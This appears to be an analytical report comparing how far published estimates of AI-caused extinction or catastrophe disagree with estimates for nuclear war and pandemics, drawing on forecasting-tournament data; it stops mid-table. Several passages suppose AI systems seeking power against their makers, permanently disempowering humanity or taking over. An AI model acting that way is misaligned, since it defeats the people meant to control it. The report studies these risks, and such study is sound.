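# The wide spread of AI catastrophe estimates, compared with estimates for nuclear war and pandemics

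## What are estimates of AI catastrophe, and how far apart are they?

An AI catastrophe estimate is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. People in the field call it p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Researchers, philosophers and company heads have published such estimates since at least 2008, usually as a bare percentage. The estimates range from below one in a million to above 99 percent. Estimates for nuclear war and pandemics are usually said to be much closer together.

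Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others also include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society.

### What kind of probability this is

Some probabilities come from counting past events. A passenger's chance of dying in a plane crash, for example, is based on a century of flight records. There are no past AI extinctions to count, so a probability for one is a degree of belief, meaning how confident a person is that it will happen. Someone who puts a disaster at 10 percent should find it about as believable as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten.

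Degrees of belief can still be good or bad. A forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance of rain on a hundred days is doing well if it rains on about ten of them. That check needs many forecasts and many outcomes. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock made vague prophecies testable by tying them to an objective measure, setting a deadline, and waiting. Waiting does not work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to check the forecast if it happened. Survival would not refute a 10 percent estimate either, since that estimate gave survival a 90 percent chance.

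Estimates also need a clearly defined outcome. In the main forecasting surveys, a catastrophe is the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction is a fall of the human population below 5,000. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (Aird, 2020) explains that this includes unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia as well as extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also treats the impossibility of recovery as the defining feature, which excludes the Black Death because Europe recovered after losing a third of its people. A world in which AI systems permanently hold all the power could qualify even if nobody had died. One person can therefore consistently assign a fairly high probability to existential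 catastrophe and a low one to extinction, but not the reverse, because every extinction is also an existential catastrophe.

Suppose five people estimate the probability of the same disaster at 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 50 percent. The median, or middle answer, is 1 percent. The 25th percentile, the point with a quarter of the answers below it, is 0.1 percent, and the 75th is 10 percent. The middle half of the answers therefore spans a factor of 100, or two orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The mean is about 12 percent, mostly because of the highest answer. If that answer were 99 percent instead, the mean would rise to 22 percent and the median would not change. Factors are misleading near the top of the scale, where going from 50 to 99 percent is only about a doubling but cuts the chance of avoiding the disaster from one in two to one in a hundred.

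### Six people and their numbers

The table lists six much-quoted positions. "Unstated" marks what the person, as quoted, left out.

| Person | Date | Figure | Outcome | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad, philosopher | 2021 | 0.00002% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | Up to 2026 | Unstated; less likely than an asteroid strike | Extinction | Unstated |
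| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer | September 2026 | About 10%, "not unreasonable" | Extinction | Perhaps ten years or less |
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Unstated |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | Unstated | 99.9% or 99.99% | "Doom", otherwise unstated | Unstated |

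Yampolskiy's estimate is about five million times Thorstad's. But people usually copy these figures from list to list without the original wording, and several of them look different when read with it.

Thorstad's number comes from a review of a draft of Carlsmith (2022), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which examines one route to disaster, in which AI systems seek power against their makers' intentions and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to comment on the draft, and Carlsmith collected their replies in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Thorstad was among the reviewers who gave a probability, which was one in five million. That figure excludes other routes, such as a terrorist building a plague with an AI system's help, so quoting it as Thorstad's p(doom) stretches it. Carlsmith's own estimate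 for the same question began at 5 percent and had passed 10 percent by May 2022. Thorstad remains unpersuaded by the argument, and in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that nobody has yet established a strong enough version of the claim that AI agents with many different goals would tend to seek power.

LeCun has given no number. Grey and Segerie list LeCun at "<0.01%", a widely circulated figure, but LeCun's own remark was that extinction by AI is less likely than extinction by asteroid. Ord puts the asteroid risk at about one in a million over a century, so taking the comparison literally and using Ord's figure would give a ceiling of 0.0001 percent, a hundred times lower than the listed one. In a later remark that Scribner quotes, LeCun called any guess a wild one and doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which sets a much looser ceiling, and neither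 remark supports a precise estimate.

The error runs the other way for Amodei. His 25 percent was for things going "really, really badly", as quoted in *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026). *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and then lists Amodei at 10 to 25 percent. The quoted remark doesn't support that, since a surveillance state run with AI, or a war that killed a few hundred million people, would presumably count as going really badly without causing human extinction.

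Scribner's article puts Yampolskiy's estimate at 99.99 percent, while Grey and Segerie's list puts it at 99.9 percent. The first figure implies a one in ten thousand chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the second a one in a thousand chance. Neither has a time limit, which makes such a high number easier to defend because the catastrophe could happen at any time in the future.

Hinton has changed both his figure and the event it describes. According to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Hinton said in 2023 that there was about a 10 percent chance that AI would have catastrophic consequences for humanity, and he raised the number a year later. By October 2026, his estimate was a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction over the coming decades. Harford quotes the version in the table, from a BBC interview in which Hinton added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

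### The dispute of September 2026

That interview was part of a public argument that brought p(doom) from specialist forums into the general press. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI labs were "gambling with our lives". The same day Hubinger, still at the company, wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

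This p(doom) is unusually well specified because it names an outcome and a period, and the person who holds it wrote it down themselves. Within days, news reports had omitted or changed some of these details. CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, omits the time limit. Shendruk quotes the post correctly but a few lines later gives the deadline as 2030, which shortens ten years to about four. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) attributes the figure to Coxon. Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it might kill everyone before the end of *this* decade, and confusion between the two posts may explain the last two errors.

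*Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) raises a more serious doubt, reporting that Hubinger called current risks low and meant the 10 percent for a future without proper safeguards. The quoted sentences contain no such condition. If Hubinger did intend one, the 10 percent is not an overall estimate, which would also have to allow for the chance that people do put safeguards in place.

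凤凰网 reports that Hinton, speaking to the BBC on 9 September, considered 10 percent reasonable and 1 percent silly, but also said that nobody knew how to work out the probability. These statements are slightly inconsistent, because someone who can rule out 1 percent knows at least a rough lower bound.

Later that month Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, objected that Hinton's number had no basis in science or research, and that a scientist's saying it did not make it scientific. Hinton replied in October, in an interview with the *Guardian*, that the number was never a prediction and was meant to tell people that something extremely serious might really happen. Nobody, he said, would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10 percent chance of overturning. Hinton thus largely conceded Huang's point about method but defended the number as a warning. This makes the number harder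 to compare with others. Tables list all the estimates in the same column, but a figure chosen to convey seriousness hardly measures the same quantity as one reached by working through an argument step by step.

Shendruk goes further than Huang and calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Harford more mildly argues that people make predictions for small talk, attention and reputation as well as to guide decisions, and doubts that swapping p(doom) figures is a good way into serious conversations about AI. Harford reports one attempt to do better, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast losses of fixed size by fixed dates. They put the chance that AI kills about a billion people below 0.5 percent by 2030 and below 5 percent by 2050. The project also covers losses as small as a thousand lives, which people will be able to observe and which may provide evidence about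 larger losses.

Anderson gives figures from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 forecasting exercise. AI specialists put the chance of extinction by AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-term questions, put it at 0.4 percent. Hubinger's estimate for a single decade is more than three times the specialists' estimate for the rest of the century. AI progressed very rapidly in the four years between those two estimates, so part of the gap may reflect new information rather than disagreement.

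### The figures for nuclear war and pandemics

Comparisons usually start with Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which gives one person's estimates for the whole range of risks. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from "unaligned" AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Ord intends these figures only to give the right order of magnitude, and says each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Even so, the low end for AI (about 3 percent) is well above the high end for nuclear war (0.3 percent). Aird found a factor of 3 surprisingly confident for such a subject, and could not tell whether the AI figure covers only systems that pursue their own goals or also obedient systems controlled by a malicious owner.

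Aird (2020) gathered other people's estimates of the same risks in a database. An informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks produced median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100. In a 2015 report, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong estimated the chance that civilization would collapse permanently or all human life would end within a century. James Fodor published a reply to Ord in 2020 with much lower estimates, which he asked readers not to take very seriously.

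| Estimate | AI | Engineered pandemic | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 (existential catastrophe by 2120) | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Conference survey, 2008 (extinction by 2100) | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 (permanent collapse or extinction within 100 years) | 0–10% | 0.0001% | 0.005% |
| Fodor, 2020 (within 100 years; existential catastrophe for AI, extinction for pandemics) | 0.05% | 0.0002% | none |

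The highest estimate for nuclear war is 200 times the lowest, while Yampolskiy's estimate for AI catastrophe is five million times Thorstad's. People have this contrast in mind when they call AI the exceptional case.

In the pandemic column, the highest figure is 30,000 times the lowest. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's 2017 paper alone spans a factor of 5,000, putting the *yearly* chance of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic between 0.0000016 and 0.008 percent. Excluding Pamlin and Armstrong's range, which starts at zero, the highest AI figure is only 200 times the lowest, the same ratio as for nuclear war.

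So the size of the AI spread depends a good deal on who is asked. The six people in the earlier table are famous partly because their views are extreme, and nobody has compiled a similar table for nuclear war. The handful of researchers in Aird's database are also less independent than they look because, as Aird warns, many had probably seen one another's estimates. A fair comparison would ask the same people about all the risks, using the same wording.

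### Three explanations for the spread

Commentators usually give one of three explanations for the spread in AI estimates. The first is that people are answering different questions. Amodei, Hubinger and Thorstad, for example, were talking about different events over different periods. If that is the main cause, estimates should be much closer together when everyone is asked about the same outcome by the same date.

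Others see two opposed groups, one alarmed and one dismissive, that expect AI to develop in different ways. If they are right, better wording would help little, and the answers should cluster around two values.

The most sceptical explanation for the spread is that nobody can know the probability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Shendruk quotes, argue that forecasters of AI extinction have no special knowledge, evidence or models that make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for a situation with no sound basis for any single probability. If AI catastrophe is such a case, careful people who consider the same question and evidence should still give widely different estimates, and more discussion should do little to narrow the differences.

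## Is the spread really wider for AI than for nuclear war and pandemics?

All three explanations assume that AI estimates are unusually far apart. The 2022 tournament allows a fair test because the same people estimated several risks under the same definitions. The result depends a good deal on how spread is measured.

### Percentage points, ratios and log-odds

Suppose three people put risk A at 1, 10 and 90 percent, and risk B at 0.0001, 0.01 and 1 percent. Their estimates for A span 89 percentage points, compared with about 1 for B. But the spread is wider for B when measured as a ratio, because the highest estimate for B is 10,000 times the lowest, compared with 90 times for A.

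Differences in percentage points matter to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention, because expected deaths rise in direct proportion to the probability. Going from 1 to 90 percent adds far more expected deaths than going from one in a million to one in ten thousand. Ratios matter more to someone who wants to know how differently two people see the world. Someone who estimates one in a million and someone who estimates one in a hundred must have very different ideas of how a disaster would happen, but their answers would nearly overlap on a chart in percentage points.

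Log-odds avoid the distortion that ratios produce near the top of the scale. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 1 percent means odds of 1 to 99, and 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base ten, 1 percent is about −2, 50 percent is 0 and 99 percent is about +2, so equal confidence in disaster and in safety gives values equally far from 0.

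The distance between two people's estimates in log-odds is the amount of evidence needed to bring one person to the other's position. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, an observation that is ten times more likely if the disaster is coming than if it is not adds exactly 1 to a person's log-odds, wherever that person started. Risk A spans about 3 on this scale and risk B about 4, so B is still wider, though by less than before. For small probabilities, log-odds and plain ratios give nearly the same comparison.

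An answer of exactly zero has no logarithm, so an analyst can either drop it or replace it with a tiny number. Dropping it removes a real sceptic, who probably meant "too small to bother with". Replacing it with one in a quadrillion instead of one in a billion widens the range by six orders of magnitude, and that extra width comes from the analyst's choice rather than from any forecaster.

The distance between the highest and lowest answers is also a flawed measure of disagreement because it tends to grow with the number of people who answer, even when the underlying degree of disagreement is the same. Suppose the logarithms of people's answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The highest answer would typically be about 2,500 times the lowest among 14 people, and about 100,000 times the lowest among 100 people.

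The gap between the highest and lowest estimates tends to widen as more people give one, and far more people have published a p(doom) than a probability of nuclear extinction. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) list four earlier survey projects that asked nuclear specialists for probabilities. The forecasts they report from each project come from between 11 and 79 specialists. They add that researchers in the field have been cautious about putting numbers on unlikely catastrophes. With few estimates published, extreme ones will be rare. The distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles is a better measure of spread, because it stays roughly the same however many people take part.

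### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. About 30 of the experts worked on AI, 14 on nuclear weapons, 14 on biological risks, and 15 on existential risk in general. Participants estimated the chance of catastrophe and of extinction by the end of 2030, 2050 and 2100. Under the XPT's detailed rules, deaths from nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause, counted as deaths from nuclear weapons.

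Participants first forecast alone and wrote out their reasons. They then joined teams, debated their forecasts, and could revise them. Forecasters in 2022 couldn't be paid according to what happens by 2100, so for the later dates the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", in which each person also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer and earned more for predicting it accurately. The organisers also gave prizes for persuasive reasoning. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts, so most of the original disagreement remains in the final answers.

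The tournament's set-up could have affected the spread. The organisers showed participants earlier estimates of each risk, which probably pulled their answers together. The lists of earlier estimates for AI and nuclear war were about equally wide, although most of the AI figures were 5 percent. The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42 percent of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has put much money and attention into AI risk, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. All the answers also predate ChatGPT, which was released a month after the tournament closed.

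### What the individual answers look like

The organisers published every forecast. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* uses them to compare extinction estimates across risks. It leaves out forecasts of zero and expresses the rest as yearly risks from 2023 to 2100. The table converts those yearly figures back into the risk for the whole period. "Non-human causes" include asteroids and volcanoes, but not diseases.

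| Extinction by 2100, all participants | AI | Nuclear war | Non-human causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest answer above zero | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 670 million |
| 5th percentile | 0.00009% | 0.0007% | 0.000015% |
| Median | 1% | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| 95th percentile | 37% | 4% | 1% |
| Highest answer | 92% | 50% | 50% |
| 95th percentile divided by 5th | 390,000 | 5,700 | 66,000 |

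Between the 5th and 95th percentiles, estimates are spread more widely for AI than for nuclear war. The ratio of the 95th percentile to the 5th is about 70 times larger for AI. The gap between those percentiles is also larger for AI in log-odds (5.8, compared with 3.8 for nuclear war) and in percentage points (37, compared with 4). Over the full range, the nuclear estimates are more widely spread. The highest is 500 billion times the lowest, compared with about 90 billion times for AI, but that result depends on one or two people who entered very small numbers.

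Including answers of exactly zero can change even this result. Seven of 163 participants gave AI extinction a probability of zero, and ten of 161 did so for nuclear extinction. When these answers are included, the 5th percentile for nuclear war is zero and the ratio becomes infinite, while the AI ratio stays finite. This shows that comparisons based on the extreme low end are unreliable, not that nuclear war is the more disputed risk.

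On a ratio scale, practically all the additional disagreement about AI, compared with nuclear war, comes from people who think extinction is unlikely but differ over how unlikely. The 95th percentile is 37 times the median for AI and 40 times the median for nuclear war, so estimates above the median vary about equally widely for both risks. Below the median, AI estimates vary far more. The median is about 11,000 times the 5th percentile for AI, but only about 140 times for nuclear war.

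The spread is probably wider for AI than for nuclear war, even though some of the variation may come from the difficulty of estimating very low probabilities. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the tournament's lead researcher concedes that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". A survey of the public that the organisers ran alongside the tournament supports him. When they asked for odds instead of percentages, and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median estimate of extinction from all causes fell by about six orders of magnitude. A sceptic's choice between 0.01 and 0.00001 percent may therefore reflect the question format as much as any belief. But the tournament participants used the same format for nuclear war, where the typical probability is lower still and the format should distort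 answers more. A likely reason for the wider spread on AI is that everybody accepts that nuclear weapons exist and can destroy cities, which discourages extremely low answers, whereas a sceptic about AI can doubt that dangerous AI will ever exist.

Geologists and astronomers have a long record of impacts and eruptions to work from. Even so, participants' estimates for non-human causes differed by a factor of 66,000, more than their estimates for nuclear war. A spread of several orders of magnitude is evidently not unique to new technology.

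Those figures pool everyone, so they mix disagreement within each group with the gap between groups. Even among the 88 superforecasters who answered the AI question, the highest estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. Many of the answers that appear clumped near zero on an ordinary chart are orders of magnitude apart. Thorstad's estimate of one in five million would not have put him in the most sceptical tenth of this group, though it covered a shorter period and a narrower event. The superforecasters' estimates of nuclear extinction were closer together and formed a rough bell curve on the log scale, with one outlier at one in a trillion.

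The 29 AI specialists gave much higher numbers. Two were far below the rest, and the other 27 were spread fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty. On a log scale, the specialists disagreed roughly as much as the superforecasters did about AI, and more than they did about nuclear war. The general existential-risk experts agreed most closely, and their answers on AI differed by only one or two orders of magnitude. Among the public, the standard deviation of the logarithms was practically the same for AI as for nuclear war, but the interquartile range was much larger for AI.

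The nuclear specialists were an exception, differing somewhat more about nuclear extinction than about AI. If knowing a subject well makes people disagree about it more, the apparently wider spread of AI estimates would be partly due to AI researchers supplying so many of them. But the AI specialists do not clearly show the same pattern, and with 14 people in the nuclear group, one or two unusual answers could produce that group's result.

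In most groups, the spread was also wider for 2030 than for 2100. AI specialists' estimates of extinction by 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude, and the general experts, who had nearly agreed about 2100, disagreed widely about 2030. This is probably because people disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive. Someone who expects it in 2029 and someone who expects it in 2060 can give the same estimate for 2100, but must give very different estimates for 2030.

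Nuclear weapons already exist, so forecasters can't disagree about when they will arrive. Williams and colleagues convert the tournament's median forecasts for nuclear catastrophe into yearly rates, which barely change across the three horizons (0.11, 0.12 and 0.11 percent a year for the specialists). Between the 2030 and 2100 questions, superforecasters' median rose 74-fold for nuclear extinction and 3,800-fold for AI extinction.

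### The gap between experts and superforecasters

Another comparison is between the typical expert and the typical superforecaster. The medians for AI come from Hadshar, who wrote up those results with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament. The institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* gives the medians for nuclear war, and Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives those for diseases. The experts in each row are specialists in that risk.

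| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 8% | 4% | 2 | 4 |
| Engineered-pathogen catastrophe | 3% | 0.8% | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Natural-pathogen catastrophe | 0.85% | 1% | 0.85 | −0.15 |
| AI extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| Engineered-pathogen extinction | 1% | 0.01% | 100 | 1 |
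| Natural-pathogen extinction | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 5.6 | 0.008 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the two groups were furthest apart on AI "in percentage point terms". But the ratio between their estimates is barely larger for AI extinction than for nuclear extinction, and it is far larger for engineered pathogens than for either.

The comparison also depends on the date. For extinction by 2030, the expert median was 200 times the superforecaster median for AI and 20 times for nuclear war. The ratios were 37 and 12 for 2050, and nearly equal for 2100. The two groups therefore disagreed much more about AI than about nuclear war over the next few years, but about equally over the whole century.

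Dividing each group's median estimate for AI extinction by its median for AI catastrophe shows roughly what share of AI catastrophes the group expects to end in extinction. The share is about 18 percent for superforecasters and 25 percent for experts, though a ratio of two medians need not match any individual's own ratio. The groups nearly agree on this share and disagree mainly about whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all.

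With nuclear war, the disagreement is more about what would follow. The groups differ by a factor of two on the chance of a catastrophe, but the implied chance that a catastrophe would kill everyone is about 2 percent for superforecasters and 7 percent for specialists. The institute suggests that differing views on nuclear winter explain this. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global exchange would. Participants also pointed to people in the Arctic and on remote Pacific islands as possible survivors, since no one would target them. For engineered pathogens, the implied figures are about 1 percent and 33 percent, a much wider gap.

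But that last comparison is weak evidence. The organisers kept the questions on disease catastrophe and extinction out of the main tournament because they feared that written arguments would give useful ideas to someone who wanted to build a weapon. Participants answered them only in surveys before and after the tournament, without giving reasons, and just seven biological specialists completed the second survey. According to Williams, superforecasters' median for extinction by an engineered pathogen fell by an order of magnitude between the surveys while the experts' rose slightly, so the gap between the two groups was nearer tenfold in the first survey. Some of the change may reflect which participants dropped out.

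The main tournament asked about a pathogen that kills more than 1 percent of humanity within five years. The gap between specialists and superforecasters was modest, with medians of 10.25 and 4 percent if the pathogen was engineered, and 8.14 and 3.63 percent if it was not. For natural outbreaks, the teams could start from history, and they most commonly used a rate of 0.3 to 0.35 percent a year. Several noted that this would imply a 20 to 24 percent chance by 2100. Participants argued about how much modern medicine had lowered the rate, but such arguments rarely produce disagreements of several orders of magnitude.

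None of this measures how far individuals differ about pandemics. Williams gives only medians, and nobody seems to have published an analysis of the pathogen answers like the one for AI, nuclear war and non-human causes. A later study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) gained certain abilities in biology. But that event is thousands of times smaller than a catastrophe as the tournament defines it, so how far forecasters agree about it would be weak evidence of how far they agree about extinction.

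### A larger study of nuclear war

The tournament's main weakness on nuclear war is that it had only 14 specialists. Williams and colleagues asked 110 specialists, 41 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median expert or superforecaster reported spending nine hours on the study's two surveys.

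| Group | Median | Middle half of answers | 75th percentile divided by 25th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1–18.5% | 18.5 |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15–2.3% | 15 |
| Public | 10% | 1–35% | 35 |

A quarter of nuclear experts think such a war has at most a 1 percent chance, and another quarter think the chance is nearly 20 percent or more. Experts still disagree this widely even though nuclear weapons have existed for about eighty years. Williams and colleagues write that the experts' answers varied more than the superforecasters', with a standard deviation of 18.4 percentage points against 5.3. Measured as ratios, the ranges covered by the middle half of each group's answers are almost equally wide. The experts' answers are more scattered in percentage points largely because they are higher.

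The same experts also estimated the chances of various events by 2030, and the spread varied greatly within one field. For a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the middle half of the answers ran from 10 to 45 percent, a factor of 4.5. For a conflict between India and Pakistan with at least 500 deaths, it ran from 5 to 50 percent, a factor of 10. For a deliberate nuclear detonation other than a test, it ran from 0.1 to 10 percent, a factor of 100, and for an accidental one, from 0.01 to 10 percent, a factor of 1,000. Nuclear specialists can evidently disagree by orders of magnitude when an event is rare and has few precedents.

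The tournament's data are evidence against the idea that AI extinction estimates are far apart only because extinction is a remote event, as estimates for any remote event would be. Participants thought nuclear extinction about ten times less likely than AI extinction. If rarity alone explained the spread, their nuclear estimates should have been more scattered than their AI estimates, but they were less scattered.

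The larger study also shows how much a nuclear estimate depends on the panel. Its superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that nuclear war would kill 10 million people by 2045. In the tournament two years earlier, superforecasters gave a 1.83 percent chance that it would kill more than 10 percent of humanity, some 800 million people, by 2050. One person could not consistently hold both views, because any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, and the tournament's five extra years account for only about 0.3 percentage points at its own yearly rate. Either the two panels differed in outlook, or people barely adjust their answers to the size of the disaster. In both cases, the nuclear figures are less reliable than their reputation suggests.

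### How far the premise holds

The spread is wider for AI than for nuclear war, but by less than the well-known estimates suggest. When the same people answer the same question about both, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is wider for AI extinction than for nuclear extinction by something like two orders of magnitude. The difference is largest for estimates covering the next few years. But the nuclear estimates also span more than three orders of magnitude, which someone who accepts the usual account would not expect.

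The evidence does not establish that estimates vary more for AI than for pandemics. The individual answers on pandemics have not been examined as closely, and the one large gap between the medians, on engineered pathogens, suggests the opposite.

All the extinction figures date from 2022, and opinion on AI has had more reason to shift since then than opinion on the other risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert and the median superforecaster both put the chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 above 50 percent, so the two medians must be within a factor of two of each other. The two groups were further apart on AI catastrophe and extinction in 2022, but the 2026 question concerned a different event, which may explain the closer agreement better than any change of mind.

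## How much of the spread comes from people answering different questions?

In the 2026 survey, an event counted as a "major AI-driven harm event" if it killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion of damage. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave such an event a 62 percent chance by 2050. The median estimate for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by the same year was 1 percent if AI progresses slowly and 5 percent if it progresses rapidly. A journalist could truthfully quote either 62 or 5 percent as the experts' estimate of the danger from AI.

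A p(doom) figure alone doesn't specify the outcome, the time frame, the assumptions, or what it takes for AI to count as the cause. Two people who agree completely about the future will give different numbers if they make different choices about these.

### The outcome

The tournament's extinction question was narrow. In a 2021 survey, 44 people working on long-term AI risk answered a much broader one, giving the probability that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Their median was 30 percent, ten times the AI specialists' 3 percent for extinction. But a world where billions of people live in comfort under AI systems that nobody can overrule could fit the survey's description without counting as extinction.

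Many of the sceptical arguments in the tournament were only about the extinction threshold. Teams pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand in uncontacted tribes, and that an AI system pursuing some other goal would be unlikely to search every small island for survivors. These are good reasons to give extinction a low probability, but they aren't relevant to whether humanity could permanently lose control. One critic of a later study thought its definition, which involved population and economic collapse, covered only about a quarter of the AI takeovers worth worrying about. The critic expected the economy to boom after a takeover and whoever was in power to keep some humans alive.

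Nuclear war and pandemics are easier to define because the harm is mostly deaths, which people can count. Even so, "the chance of nuclear war" is vague. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided the phrase in the tournament so that nobody would have to decide which uses of a nuclear weapon amount to a war. Its questions covered nuclear attacks by terrorists, but not reactor accidents, dirty bombs, weapons tests or accidental detonations. The death threshold also varies, from 10 million for Williams and colleagues to 800 million in the tournament.

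### The deadline

Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent covers ten years, Ord's 10 percent covers a hundred, and Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent has no time limit. Comparing them requires an assumption about how the risk changes over time. The simplest assumption is that the yearly risk *r* is constant, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe for *n* years is (1 − *r*)^*n*.

A 10 percent risk over ten years means a 0.9 chance of getting through them, so the yearly risk *r* is about 1.05 percent. There are 7.4 ten-year periods between 2026 and 2100, and 0.9^7.4 is about 0.46, so the risk by 2100 is about 54 percent. It reaches 99.9 percent after about 650 years. If the yearly risk is constant, Hubinger's and Yampolskiy's numbers could express the same belief, while Ord's, though the same number as Hubinger's, implies a yearly risk only a tenth as high.

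A constant rate suits nuclear catastrophe fairly well, since every year brings some chance of a crisis or a false alarm, and the tournament's forecasts implied nearly the same yearly risk at every horizon. The AI forecasts implied a much higher average yearly risk after 2030 than before it. Superforecasters gave AI catastrophe a 0.01 percent chance by 2030, which at a constant rate would grow to only about 0.1 percent by 2100. Their forecast for 2100 was 2.13 percent, about twenty times higher.

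A constant rate doesn't work for AI because most accounts of AI catastrophe tie the danger to one transition, the arrival of systems that outdo people at nearly everything. The risk is small before the transition. Afterwards, either the disaster has happened or people have learned to control such systems, and the yearly risk falls again. Suppose two people think the transition has a 90 percent chance of happening by 2100 and, if it happens, a 20 percent chance of ending in disaster. Both will put the risk of disaster by 2100 at 18 percent. If one of them gives the transition a 50 percent chance of coming within ten years and the other gives it 5 percent, their ten-year risk estimates are 10 percent and 1 percent. The first person sounds like Hubinger, but puts the risk by 2100 at 18 percent instead of 54.

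An undated p(doom) of 10 percent makes sense only if the danger eventually passes. If the yearly risk stayed constant forever, every undated figure would have to be 100 percent.

The contrast with nuclear war is not perfect. Some tournament participants spread the nuclear risk evenly over time, while others thought the period up to the end of 2024 unusually dangerous because of the war in Ukraine and tension between China and the United States. The superforecasters' estimates of nuclear *extinction* were also 74 times as high for 2100 as for 2030, when a constant rate would make them only about ten times as high. A steady rate is reasonable for natural pandemics, which have a long history, but much less so for engineered ones, since the tools for making them are still improving.

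### The condition

Some people state the chance of catastrophe outright, and others state the chance if advanced AI is built. If only advanced AI can cause the catastrophe, the two figures are connected by a simple product:

P(catastrophe by the date) = P(advanced AI by the date) × P(catastrophe given advanced AI)

Two people can agree that advanced AI, if built, would carry a 6 percent risk of catastrophe and still give overall estimates that differ sevenfold. If one thinks advanced AI has a 13 percent chance of arriving within the forecast period and the other thinks it has a 90 percent chance, their overall estimates are 0.8 and 5.4 percent.

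The tournament's organisers tested such a condition in a closing survey. They asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070, meaning cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or a comparably profound transformation. In a second version, participants assumed "transformative AI", meaning a year in which the world economy is more than 15 percent larger than in any earlier year. The table compares the median answers with those the same people gave in the tournament without either assumption.

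| Question | Superforecasters | AI specialists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
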